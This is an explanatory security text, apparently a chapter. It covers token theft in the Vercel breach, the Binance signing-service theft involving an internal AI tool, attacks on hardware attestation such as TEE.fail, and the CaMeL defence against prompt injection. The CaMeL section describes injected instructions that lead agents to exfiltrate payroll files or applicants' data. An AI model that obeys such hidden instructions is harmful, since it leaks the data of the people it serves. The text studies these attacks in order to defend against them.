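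1. The application creates a pair of keys, one private and one public.
2. When it requests a token, it signs a short message with the private key. The issuer ties the token to a hash of the matching public key.
3. For every later request, the application signs a new message that contains the address it is calling, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token.
4. The service checks the signature with the public key included in the message, and accepts the request only if

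hash of that public key = hash tied to the token.

A thief who finds the token in a log file or database can't sign the message, so the service refuses the request. A copied message is valid only for a short time and for one address.

DPoP would probably not have stopped the Vercel attack. The intruder was inside Context.ai's cloud servers, where the company's application would have needed its private key to sign requests. There is also some reason to think the intruder could read the application's secrets. Google expects a web application to send its own secret with a refresh token, so if the intruder used a refresh token, they presumably had the secret too. Neither company says which kind of token the intruder used, and an access token would have worked without the secret for up to an hour.

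If the private key had been in hardware that signs on request but never releases it, the intruder could have used the token only while inside Context.ai's systems. That access would have ended once Context.ai closed the servers.

DPoP requires very little of users, because their applications do the signing. Most of the work falls to developers, who have to protect the keys, and the service at the other end has to support the standard too. DPoP is easier to add to the company's own assistant than to an outside tool, because the company controls both the assistant and the document store. The company would have to keep the key where the plugin's script and the serving library can't read it, or DPoP would add little protection.

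### Making stored secrets unreadable

Vercel could also have limited the damage at the last step by marking every password and key as sensitive. Its bulletin reports no theft of variables marked that way, so the attacker would probably have found little worth taking. This would have been less convenient for developers, who can't look up a sensitive value later and have to keep their own copy or issue a new one. In April, Trend Micro noted that developers still had to choose the setting for each variable. Vercel's bulletin now lists "stronger defaults" among its improvements, without specifying what they are.

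Customers still had to replace any key the attacker might have read. Vercel warns that deleting a project or even the whole account isn't enough, because a stolen database password works until someone changes it at the database.

### Closing a server does not cancel its tokens

The same applies to OAuth tokens. Context.ai noticed the intrusion in March, hired the security firm CrowdStrike to investigate, and shut down the servers and the Office Suite. It did not learn until 19 April, with information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken users' tokens too. Shutting down the servers did not cancel the tokens that opened Google accounts, because Google had issued them.

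An application can ask Google to cancel the tokens it holds. Context.ai didn't say in its statement whether it did so in March. Cancelling them would have come too late if the attacker had already moved from the employee's Google account into Vercel. But it would hardly have disrupted users, because Context.ai was closing the product anyway.

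## The Binance theft: an internal AI tool and a signing service

A thief who copies a token can usually use it from anywhere until it expires or someone cancels it, as the Vercel attack showed. A hardware-backed credential is harder to steal because its secret key is held in a chip or device that uses the key on request but does not release it. Thieves can still profit from a key they cannot copy if they can get its owner's systems to use it for them. On 29 October 2026, attackers took about $6.34 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Binance found no evidence that any wallet's private key had leaked, and its own signing service appears to have signed the transfers.

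### A challenge and its signed response

Most people meet hardware-backed credentials when they log in. A security key is a small device that the user plugs into a computer or taps against a phone. A passkey does the same job with a key stored on the phone or laptop, although some passkeys leave the hardware in encrypted form to sync between devices through an online account. Many laptops also have a security chip that can hold a key identifying the machine to the company's network. Data centres use hardware security modules, which are hardened devices that sign for programs, often many times a second and without anyone pressing a button.

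Logging in with a security key works like this:

1. When the employee registers the device, it creates a private key and a public key, and gives the service only the public one.
2. At each login, the service sends a challenge, which is a long random number it has never used before.
3. The employee touches the device, which signs the challenge and the website's address with the private key.
4. The service lets the employee in if

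verify(public key, signed message, signature) = true.

A recorded login can't be reused because each login has a different challenge. A fake website also fails because the signed message contains the wrong address.

The signature proves only that the private key signed this exact message. The request may still be illegitimate, and the employee may not have known what they were approving, since most security keys have no screen. After the login, the service usually gives the browser an ordinary token, which malware on the laptop can steal. Attackers did this before the $1.5 billion theft from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025. *Safe{Wallet} Confirms North Korean TraderTraitor Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (The Hacker News, 2025) reports that they took over a developer's active Amazon cloud sessions, which got them past the second factor.

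The company with the assistant would face the same limit if it moved the service account's key into a chip. The plugin's script could no longer copy the key, but it could still use the chip to sign, because it runs under the account that is allowed to do so.

### How Binance held its keys

A cryptocurrency payment also depends on a signature, but the signed message is a transaction instead of a random number. The blockchain, the public ledger that records the payment, accepts a transfer if the signature is valid and the wallet has enough money, but it cannot check whether the owner intended the transfer.

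Exchanges keep some of their customers' money offline and the rest in hot wallets, which stay online so that withdrawals are quick. Crypto Valley Journal's *Inside the Binance hack* explains that a request to withdraw from a hot wallet first goes to a signing system, which checks it against the exchange's policies and then signs it with the wallet's key.

Binance's wallets use multi-party computation (MPC), according to Mynavi News' *Binance、約1兆円規模の暗号資産被害の手口を公表* (2026). MPC splits control of a private key among several parties, who produce a signature together without ever assembling the key. In a simple version, three machines hold numbers that add up to the private key:

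x = x₁ + x₂ + x₃.

Some signature schemes compute a signature as s = k + c·x, where k is a random number used once and c depends on the message. Each machine can work out its own part, k₁ + c·x₁ and so on, and the three parts add up to

(k₁ + k₂ + k₃) + c·(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) = k + c·x,

which is the same signature the whole key would have produced. (All the sums are remainders after division by a large prime.) Other schemes need more complicated steps. Accounts of Binance's report mention no hardware security module or other particular device, so it is unclear what hardware, if any, protected the pieces.

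MPC protects against a thief who breaks into one machine and steals one piece of the key, but not against a bad request if every machine signs whatever the signing service sends it.

### From a search result to three engineers' computers

Binance published its own initial findings on 3 November 2026, and outside experts have yet to review them. Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* describes the findings in detail.

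In June, an engineer who helped run the wallet systems searched online for a popular AI coding tool and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that installs other software on Macs. Binance's security team noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials. By then the attackers knew the engineer's role and who else worked on the wallets.

In September, someone posing as a project director contacted a different engineer through a genuine job site. After one interview with a supposed HR representative and another with the supposed chief executive of an invented company, the engineer downloaded a coding assignment onto a work computer. The assignment contained malware that replaced a legitimate Python tool with a malicious copy, and Binance's security software didn't detect it.

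Binance called this "zero-day malware". The vulnerability analyst Will Dormann objected that no such thing exists, and that two employees had run malware that the company's protection failed to recognise. Dormann is right about the term, because "zero-day" normally describes a flaw that a product's maker doesn't yet know about. An engineer in this position has a reason not to report the malware, because doing so means admitting to a job interview on a work computer. Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, therefore urges companies to promise in advance that they won't punish such reports, according to UA.News' *Expert says Binance’s internal AI was used in hack*.

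On 20 October, the attackers used the second engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over two more engineers' computers, one belonging to the engineer they had targeted in June and the other to a wallet software engineer. (ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* says they took over the engineers' "wallets", which is probably a mistake, because the attackers next found a file on a computer.) The June engineer's computer held a token with permission to deploy containers, packaged programs that a company's servers can start.

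On 29 October, the attackers used credentials stolen from the June engineer to log in to the wallet software engineer's computer. They deployed a container and ran a script in it to reach the wallet-signing service.

Binance's first account, the *Security Incident Update* published a few hours after the theft, was simpler and mentioned only one engineer's laptop. Tech Trenches, a technology newsletter, points out that Binance's newer account doesn't explain how the June break-in contributed to the one in October. It also isn't publicly clear why the signing service accepted requests from a newly deployed container.

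### The evening of 29 October

The blockchains recorded the theft itself, so outsiders could check this part. Crypto Valley Journal's timeline draws on two firms that trace cryptocurrency, TRM Labs and Elliptic:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 16:00 | The attackers place a program on Ethereum that can empty a wallet |
| 20:05 to 20:09 | Five Binance wallets send them XRP worth $296 million |
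| Just after 20:10 | Wallets on Solana and Optimism follow |
| 20:20 | The Bitcoin wallet sends 18,270 bitcoin, worth $1.47 billion |
| 20:24 | The program empties an Ethereum wallet of about $2.5 billion |
| 20:41 to 23:56 | The program takes new deposits from the same wallet at least four times |
| 00:10 | Binance cancels the program's access |

Binance puts the total stolen at about $6.34 billion, TRM at $6.36 billion and Elliptic at $6.43 billion. Binance and its partners froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of Binance's total. The issuers of some digital currencies can freeze them at a given address, but nobody can do that with bitcoin. Binance is covering the loss itself and had replaced 98% of the affected tokens by 3 November, according to Finance.ua's *Binance опублікувала попередній звіт щодо пограбування*.

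The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, the North Korean group behind the Bybit theft. The Block reports that the sister of North Korea's leader called the accusation a "grave political provocation".

### A valid signature and an authorised act

TRM concluded that the attackers got Binance's signing system to sign for them. Its main evidence is that money left wallets on nine other blockchains through ordinary signed transfers during the same attack. Live Trading News' *Binance*, which promotes a signing product but quotes TRM at length, adds that these wallets used different kinds of keys and signing schemes. One stolen key could not explain all those transfers. The attackers might have stolen all the keys at once, but then they would have had less need for the elaborate method used on Ethereum.

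That method used EIP-7702, a feature added to Ethereum in May 2025 that lets a wallet's owner sign an authorisation giving a program control of the wallet. The signature covers the blockchain's ID number, the program's address and the wallet's transaction counter, but no recipient or amount. The signed counter value must match the wallet's current one exactly, and the counter on Binance's busy wallet kept rising. The attackers obtained 50 signatures, one for each value from 18,914,775 to 18,914,824. The 35th matched, and the network discarded the other 49.

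All 50 signatures were genuine. They proved that the wallet's key had signed those 50 messages, which is all Ethereum checks. But the act was unauthorised, because nobody at Binance who was entitled to give a program control of the wallet had decided to do so. The signing service was a confused deputy, like the compiler in Hardy's story.

Better protection for the key would not have changed this. Goncalo Magalhaes, head of security at the firm Immunefi, said in The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) that once attackers control software with permission to sign, "it doesn't really matter if the key itself is secure". A hardware security module, which can reject programs that lack the right credentials, would not have helped either, because the signing service had them.

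Splitting the key may even have slowed the response. Binance paused withdrawals, but the program's authorisations were on the blockchain and kept working. To cancel them, Binance had to sign a new authorisation. Under MPC, no single person held a key that could do this immediately, whereas the attackers had needed only access to the signing service. Binance had to devise a special procedure, and cancelled the authorisations almost four hours after they were first used. TRM recommends that exchanges prepare and test such a procedure in advance.

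### What the AI tool did

Segal calls the AI tool the new element in the attack. The attackers used a tool that belonged to the victim, whereas security experts usually worry about hackers using their own AI. The other parts of the attack, including the infected installer, the fake recruiter, the reused credentials and the overly broad deployment permissions, didn't require a language model.

Tech Trenches describes "an old problem with a new label": an internal tool had too much access, and the attackers used it to reach other engineers' machines. Its criticism would also apply to the deployment token and to the container that could reach the signing service.

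The two views overlap, since Segal also lists excessive permissions among the causes. They differ over whether it mattered that the tool used AI, and Binance hasn't released enough detail to settle that. Mynavi News notes that the initial report omits which of the tool's functions the attackers abused. Public accounts also leave open what the tool was for, whose permissions it used and whether the attackers gave it instructions or altered its code. Among the public accounts, only ITPro's refers to a "flaw" in the tool. Binance's phrase is "compromised internal AI tooling".

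Two explanations fit what is known, but both are guesses. The tool may have had permission to run commands on engineers' computers, and the attackers may have used the tool to do so. In that case, an ordinary program for managing staff computers would have worked just as well, and Tech Trenches would be right. Or the attackers may have planted text that the tool's model followed while working for the other two engineers. That would be prompt injection, and restricting who could log in to the tool wouldn't have stopped it.

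Binance says it has rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which would make sense in either case. It is also keeping some of its new security measures private, according to The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026), which is reasonable for measures that attackers could study. But other companies with similar tools need to know what went wrong with this one, and Binance could probably explain that without describing its new defences.

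For now, the access problem is the better supported explanation. A company can act on it without knowing the details, by listing which machines and accounts its AI tools can control and removing any access they don't need.

### Approving large transfers separately

If any transfer worth more than $10 million had needed approval from someone outside the wallet team, neither the bitcoin nor any large amount of XRP would have moved until that person looked at the request.

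This depends on where Binance enforced the rule. The attackers sent their requests outside the normal withdrawal process, so an approval step in that process would not have stopped them. The machines that hold the pieces of the key would themselves have to require the approver's signature before signing.

The approver's computer must also be out of the attackers' reach. At Binance, the attackers controlled three engineers' computers, so they might have been able to give a colleague's approval themselves, as happened in the October attack on LiteLLM. A security key would make the approver's credential harder to steal, but it would not show what the approver was signing. The people who approved the Bybit transfer saw a routine payment but signed something else, because the attackers had altered the website of Safe{Wallet}, Bybit's wallet provider. A separate device that displays the recipient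 and amount on its own screen would help prevent this.

The Ethereum authorisations contained no amount, so a threshold based on amounts would also have missed them, even though one gave access to a wallet holding $2.5 billion. TRM therefore advises exchanges to reject such authorisations unless they are expecting them, and to treat a request for many at once as a sign of an attack. This would cause Binance little disruption if its hot wallets rarely need the feature. Requiring human approval for ordinary withdrawals would be more disruptive, because customers expect a hot wallet to send funds quickly. Attackers could also evade an amount threshold by splitting a large transfer into many just under it.

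### Limits inside the signing service

A cap on the total deals with split transfers. Suppose the signing service had refused to send out more than $100 million in any clock hour. The theft lasted from 20:05 until Binance cancelled the last permission at 00:10, which touches five clock hours. Even if nobody had intervened in that time, the attackers could have taken at most

5 × $100 million = $500 million,

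or about 8% of what they took. The $100 million is only an example, and the cap would have to come with a ban on the Ethereum authorisations, which would otherwise get around it.

With a cap, Binance probably would have intervened sooner, because its staff would have had time to react. Finance.ua reports that the first large transfers set off an internal alert, but the Bitcoin wallet was being emptied at about the same time.

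A cap also delays honest withdrawals when bad news makes many customers withdraw at once, and an exchange that stops paying can frighten its customers further. Somebody has to be able to raise the cap, and attackers would look for that person. At a minimum, people who can deploy containers should not also be able to change the cap.

TRM also recommends separate signing systems for different blockchains. The benefit would have been limited, because by TRM's count $3.79 billion of the loss was on Ethereum, so attackers who broke into only that system could still have taken 60% of the total. Liam Salsi of Talion Cyber Security made the more general point to ITPro that spreading assets keeps an intruder from taking everything at once. For an exchange, this also means keeping less money in hot wallets. That limits what attackers can take from them, whatever the signing service signs, but the exchange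 then has to refill them from offline storage more often.

### Removing standing deployment tokens

The attackers took control of the June engineer's computer on 20 October and used stolen credentials to deploy their container nine days later. If the deployment token had expired after an hour, their copy of it would have been useless by then.

The attackers could still have waited for the engineer to request a new token and copied it, because they controlled the computer. Requiring a touch on a security key for each deployment would have made this harder, although malware can wait for a touch that the engineer meant for something else. Requiring a second person to approve any container that can reach the signing service would be stronger. It would also slow urgent repairs, so the company would need someone available to approve them at night.

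Binance had already reset this engineer's credentials in June. It isn't publicly known whether the deployment token survived the reset or Binance issued it afterwards. The engineer presumably needed one for the job, and a new token with the same permissions would have left the engineer's computer as attractive a target as before. Resetting credentials locks out anyone who stole the old ones, but it doesn't limit what someone who steals the new ones can do.

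The signing service could also have blocked the container by accepting requests only from a list of the few programs that need signatures. It would then reject any other program, even one deployed with a valid token. To enforce the list, the service has to identify the program making each request. A password stored with the approved program would not be enough if the attackers could copy it into their container. Hardware that reports what a server is running can provide stronger proof.

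## Hardware attestation of AI servers and the TEE.fail attack

Suppose the company moves its assistant's model to a rented server with faster chips. Employees' contracts would then pass through a computer whose operator could, in principle, copy everything in its memory. A model developer faces a similar risk when it installs valuable weights on someone else's machines. Encryption protects data on a disk or crossing a network, but a processor normally has to decrypt data before computing with it. Both therefore want proof of what the server runs and who can read the data on it before they send anything.

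### Memory that the operator cannot read

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a processor whose memory is shielded from the machine's operator. The processor encrypts that memory and keeps other software out of it, including the host operating system and the hypervisor, the program that divides one machine among several customers. On current servers, a TEE usually protects a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP.

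Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes secure enclaves as separating the roles of the cloud provider, which runs the chip, the manufacturer, which secures it, and the customer, who controls the data. The customer has to trust Intel or AMD instead of the provider's administrators.

### Remote attestation, step by step

Shielded memory is little use to customers who can't tell whether the shield is on. Remote attestation lets them check from a distance:

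1. As the protected machine starts, the processor measures the code it loads. It hashes each component together with the result so far:

   new measurement = hash(old measurement, next component).

A change to any component changes the final value.
2. The chip holds a private key that no software on the machine should be able to read. The manufacturer issues a certificate for the matching public key.
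3. The customer sends a fresh random number as a challenge, as in a security-key login.
4. The chip signs a report containing the measurement and the random number.
5. The customer checks the signature, the certificate and the random number, then compares the measurement with the value that the approved software should produce.
6. If everything matches, the customer sends the data, encrypted for that protected machine. A developer can instead send the key that decrypts weights already stored on the server.

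A customer who completes these checks has evidence that a genuine TEE started with the approved software. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the strength of this evidence depends on the particular TEE, an up-to-date list of expected values, and the manufacturer's attestation service. The evidence also covers only startup, so the measurement stays the same if an attacker later exploits a bug in the approved software.

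### Extending the shield to the graphics chip

Large language models mostly run on graphics chips (GPUs), so protecting only the main processor would leave the model exposed. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes Nvidia's original design. The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's protected memory, so the virtual machine encrypts the data and places it in a shared area. The GPU copies the data from there and decrypts it internally. Results return the same way.

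This encryption mixes in a value that changes with every message, so the same text looks different when it is sent twice. Without that, Nertney explains, someone watching the connection could learn from the repetitions. The makers of the main processors did not take this precaution with server memory, which later made the TEE.fail attack possible.

The GPU also has to prove its identity. Nvidia burns a unique private key into each H100 during manufacturing and destroys every other copy. That key certifies a second key, which the chip uses to sign its reports. Software in the virtual machine sends the challenge and normally forwards the signed report to an Nvidia service. The service checks that Nvidia hasn't revoked the chip's certificate and compares the report with "golden measurements", the values Nvidia expects for that GPU and driver version.

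A customer therefore needs two reports, one for each chip. Intel offers a combined check for its own processors and Nvidia's H100 and B200 GPUs (Intel, 2026). Nvidia has since extended the protection to its newer Rubin GPUs, according to its *Confidential AI Solutions*.

Outsiders can examine only part of this system. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieced the design together from scattered documents and experiments because only one component, part of the driver, was open source. Customers mostly have to trust Nvidia's account of the rest, and they usually rely on Nvidia's own service to check its chips.

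### Apple's public log

Someone has to supply the expected value for step 5. If the operator supplies it, the operator could approve a version of the software that copies every request, and the attestation would still succeed.

Apple handles Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for a phone on servers called Private Cloud Compute. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a public log of the measurements of all code that runs on these servers. Apple can add entries to the log but can't remove one without detection. A user's device encrypts its request only for servers whose measurements match a logged release. Apple promises to publish the software within 90 days of logging it so researchers can inspect it.

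Apple could still write software that spies on users, but the log prevents it from running that software without leaving a permanent public record. Researchers might need up to 90 days to get the software, and more time to understand it.

For the first release of its similar service, Private AI Compute, Google instead had an outside auditor validate the design and promised further attestation and transparency later. An audit can cover things that no measurement captures, such as who may enter the building, but a user's device can't repeat the audit before each request.

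Apple's design also allows for a skilled attacker with physical access to a server. Apple takes detailed images of each server's components before sealing it and arming a tamper switch. It also hides users' identities from the system that assigns requests to servers, and each device encrypts its request for only a few of them. Suppose there were 10,000 servers and each request went to a group of 20. An attacker who controlled one server would be able to decrypt about

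20 ÷ 10,000 = 0.2% of requests,

and couldn't choose whose. (Apple doesn't give the real numbers there.)

In July 2026 the security company Sentry disclosed a flaw in this system. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that an attacker could trick a program that prepares each server at start-up into writing the attacker's files with the highest privileges. Drinor Selmanaj, Sentry's founder, used the flaw to redirect a server's activity records. According to Clubic's *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple*, these records showed which app had sent a request, the type of task and the length of the text, but not the text itself.

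A tampered server and a clean one gave identical attestation results, because attestation covered the installed software but not files that arrived outside the normal installation. Selmanaj worked in a test environment that Apple provides, not on servers handling real requests. Apple has fixed the flaw and paid $150,000 for the discovery. The episode is evidence against treating a matching measurement as a full description of a server. It also supports Apple's decision to publish its software, because an outsider could find in the source code that a safeguard that could have stopped the attack was an empty function.

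### What TEE.fail did

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik, LLC disclosed an attack on the processors' side of this arrangement. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) summarises the work. The researchers placed a device called an interposer between a server's memory and its processor and recorded the encrypted traffic. The equipment cost less than $1,000 second-hand, whereas earlier work had estimated about $170,000 for such a set-up. They also needed control of the server's operating system, which the server's operator already has.

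The attack exploits deterministic encryption. If a processor writes the same data to the same place in memory twice, the encrypted result is the same. An observer who recognises repeated values can gradually work out secrets without breaking the encryption. Intel's older TEE for personal computers didn't have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Chuang and colleagues say deterministic encryption came with the effort to protect up to a terabyte. A server for large AI models needs far more than the old limit.

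The results differed between manufacturers:

| Protection | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|
| Intel SGX and TDX | Extracted a key from a fully updated machine that let them forge any attestation report |
| AMD SEV-SNP | Extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine |
| Nvidia confidential computing | Passed Nvidia's attestation while running work with no TEE protection |

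Chuang and colleagues undermined Nvidia's GPU attestation without breaking the chip. The customer relies on software in the protected virtual machine to check the GPU, so if the report about that virtual machine is forged, the GPU's report can't be trusted either. The researchers presented a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer as if it came from their own. One of the applications they compromised this way was a front end for a language model.

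Suppose the company had rented its server from a dishonest operator with such an Intel key. The company would send its random number and receive a report containing that number and the expected measurement, with a valid signature and a certificate that led back to Intel. The company would believe that its approved software was running in sealed memory on an up-to-date processor, but the model would be running as an ordinary program, and the operator could read every contract. A developer who accepted the same report would release the decryption key and lose control of the weights.

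A key from one Intel server can sign false attestation reports for any other computer. The operator therefore wouldn't need to attack the machine it rented out, and one compromised server can affect customers who have never used it.

### "Out of scope"

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research does not change Intel's position that such physical attacks are outside the product's protection. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no fix for the same reason. Intel also indicated to the researchers that an update could not repair the memory encryption in existing processors.

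The manufacturers documented this limit before the attack, and many customers can accept it. A company that rents from a large cloud provider may mainly fear other tenants, remote intruders or an administrator who works from a desk, none of whom can normally open a server. The limit is also reasonable for a company that runs TEEs in its own locked building.

Treating physical attacks as out of scope doesn't help a customer whose adversary may be the operator, because the operator has physical access to the servers. Some blockchain networks let anyone add a server from anywhere, as long as it produces a valid attestation report. Their users don't have the protection of a guarded data centre, and attestation was supposed to make one unnecessary. A product that excludes physical attacks therefore doesn't do what these users chose it for.

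Marketing claims also go beyond the documented limits. In June 2026, Nvidia wrote that with its confidential computing "no one, not even the system's builders" can look at users' data. Nvidia's 2023 paper listed protection against interposers on memory and other connections as a goal for the H100, but excluded "sophisticated" physical attacks. It is hard to say which attacks count as sophisticated when hobbyists can build the device for under $1,000. A customer could easily conclude that their data is protected from the operator in all cases, when Intel and AMD cover only an operator who never touches the hardware.

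### Attacks and repairs in 2026

Researchers published several more attacks in 2026, and the manufacturers fixed the ones that worked through software alone:

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What it allows | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp, January | Control of the host's software | Running code inside AMD's protected virtual machines | AMD released updates |
| Fabricked, April | Control of the host's firmware | Reading protected memory and forging reports on AMD servers | AMD released updates |
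| DDRop, September | Control of the host's software and a brief physical visit | Forging reports on Intel TDX, with more limited effects on AMD | Intel and AMD called it out of scope |

The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reports that most of the updates for StackWarp came out in 2025, before its disclosure. The Fabricked attack was more serious for attestation. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that it worked every time and needed no physical access, so a cloud provider, which AMD does claim to protect against, could have used it on customers without opening a server.

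DDRop made physical attacks cheaper and easier to hide. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, built an interposer from $159 of parts that takes minutes to install and doesn't slow the memory down. It makes the processor accept old data as current, because server TEEs check that memory is encrypted but not that it is fresh. After installing it, the attacker can do the rest through software. De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest the attacker could be a technician, someone in the supply chain, or an authority that compels the provider to grant access. A customer who trusts a provider's management may still have reason to worry about each of these. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that software alone can't easily fix the weakness.

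Some leaks require neither forgery nor physical access. AMD's *TDXRay* discusses a tool that lets a host trace which parts of memory a protected Intel machine uses. This can reveal a user's prompt, because a language model's software looks up different entries for different words when converting them into tokens. AMD considers such leaks out of scope for its own product as well, and advises programmers to write code whose memory use doesn't depend on secrets.

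A genuine attestation report can also come from the wrong machine. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led research on the protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) explains that an attacker could divert a connection to a compromised machine while the user verified a legitimate one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests from WhatsApp, was among the affected systems.

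### Checking where the machine is

A customer can refuse attestation reports from unknown machines. Chuang and colleagues note that some blockchain services now check that a server is in a recognised data centre, or accept only listed processors. *TEE Anchor* (2026) calls waiting for better hardware unrealistic and instead proposes that an organisation endorse machines using a method that works across different manufacturers' TEEs.

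Apple used a similar list when it extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres. Help Net Security reported the expansion in June in *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026). The new servers use Intel TDX processors, Nvidia GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the company keeps an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the service. It also requires attestation from at least two independent vendors for components that could leak user data.

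These measures should stop someone who extracts an Intel key from a second-hand server and tries to join Apple's service with it. The server wouldn't be on the ledger, and the Intel key couldn't produce the other vendor's signature. The measures offer less protection against an insider who attaches an interposer to a listed machine. Apple says it doesn't rely on confidential computing alone, but it was still phasing in the full set of protections over the summer.

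A listed server at a large provider would be a sensible choice for the company's contracts. An insider would have to risk their job and prosecution to install an interposer, and might do that for the weights of a leading model but may not for the contracts. In both cases the customer is again trusting the provider, but only to secure its buildings and supervise its staff, not to leave the data alone.

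### If the hardware were perfect

If manufacturers closed all these gaps, an attestation report could identify exactly which software a server had started. It could also identify the weights if the measured software checked their hash before loading them. This would extend the assurance of a signed model file to the machine that runs it, but neither the report nor the signature would reveal a backdoor.

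The company's assistant could therefore pass every check and still misbehave. The TEE hides the assistant's work from the cloud provider, so the provider would be less likely to notice, and the company would have to do its own monitoring.

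## CaMeL: limiting what an agent can do when its inputs are not trusted

Attestation and logins cannot stop the company's assistant from following an instruction hidden in a supplier's contract. CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, is a design for agents that must read text an attacker may have written. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced it in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. CaMeL restricts what malicious instructions can change, on the assumption that some will get past the filters and model training that many other defences rely on.

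### Two models and an interpreter

The design extends Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), which proposed dividing an assistant's work between two language models. CaMeL has three parts:

- A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out, in a restricted form of Python. It never sees the emails, documents or web pages that the program will handle.
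- A reading model extracts information from those emails and documents when the program needs it. It cannot call tools.
- An interpreter runs the program step by step. It labels every value and, before each tool call, checks the labels against a policy for that tool.

The interpreter is ordinary software, so clever wording in an email can't make it skip a check. Each label records where a value came from and who may read it, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026). CaMeL calls these data labels capabilities, but Hardy's capabilities were permissions that a program held.

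When the program combines two values, the result carries the restrictions of both. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example from a similar system. Alex's assistant reads an email from Priya with unpublished sales figures and another from Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet. Only people who could read both emails may read a reply based on both:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}.

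The assistant therefore can't send the reply to Marco without approval. Nobody had attacked Alex's assistant, so the labels can catch ordinary mistakes too.

### "Send the report to the address in Bob's last message"

Suppose an employee gives this request to a CaMeL version of the company's assistant. The planning model knows which tools exist but hasn't seen Bob's message. It writes a program along these lines:

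```
message = get Bob's last message
address = reading model: find the email address in message
report  = get the report from the document store
send report to address
```

The interpreter then works through the program:

1. It fetches the message and labels it as untrusted text from Bob.
2. It gives the message to the reading model, which returns an address. The interpreter rejects anything that doesn't have the form of an email address, and labels the result as derived from Bob's message.
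3. It fetches the report and labels it with the people who may read it.
4. It checks the mail tool's policy. If the policy allows this report to go to this address, the interpreter sends it. Otherwise it refuses or asks the employee.

Suppose Bob's message includes text copied from a supplier, with a hidden instruction to send the payroll folder to an outside address. In an ordinary agent, the model that reads this text can also call the mail tool. CaMeL's reading model can only return an address, even if the hidden instruction fully controls its output. The planning model wrote the program before the reading model received the message, and the program has no step that opens the payroll folder.

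A more modest attack could get further by having the hidden text give a false address and describe it as Bob's new one. The reading model returns that address, which has the right form, and the program follows its planned steps and sends the report there. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes this as a flaw in the original two-model idea, which protected the choice of steps but not the data passed between them.

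CaMeL relies on the policy to catch a false address. The company might let the mail tool send a report only to people who already have permission to read it. An unknown address would fail that test, and the employee would have to decide whether to send the report. A good dialog would show that the address came from the message, so that the employee could phone Bob and check. The company could instead refuse every recipient taken from a message, which would stop the attack without needing anyone to decide but would also make the employee's request impossible to carry out.

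### What the guarantee covers

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines security in CaMeL to mean that the agent calls tools only in ways the program allows and that every call satisfies the policies. Untrusted data can still determine which of the program's existing branches runs. For example, if the program sends the report today when Bob's message mentions a deadline, and tomorrow otherwise, whoever wrote the message can choose the day but can't add another recipient.

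Neither part ensures that the content is correct. Text in a contract could cause the reading model to leave the liability clause out of a summary, and CaMeL would still deliver that summary to the correct people. Tallam and Miller (2025), who work at the security firm SentinelAI, add in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that a summary might repeat a hidden instruction, which a human reader might then follow.

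The guarantee can also fail when several CaMeL agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent got job applicants' details from a database agent, then asked a notification agent to post a summary on Slack. The coordinator treated the summary as untrusted data, but the notification agent received it as part of its request, which CaMeL assumes is safe. An instruction hidden in the database therefore made the notification agent also email the details to an outsider, even though each agent had followed CaMeL's rules.

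Their fix passes requests and untrusted data between agents separately, so the receiving agent's planning model never reads the data. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and 0.0% with the fix. A company might reasonably accept a 0.2% rate for accidental exposure, but an attacker who knew the system could deliberately target the weakness behind it, as the researchers did.

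### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark, gives an agent simulated tools for banking, Slack messaging, travel and office work. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 cases that combine a task with an attack hidden in the data.

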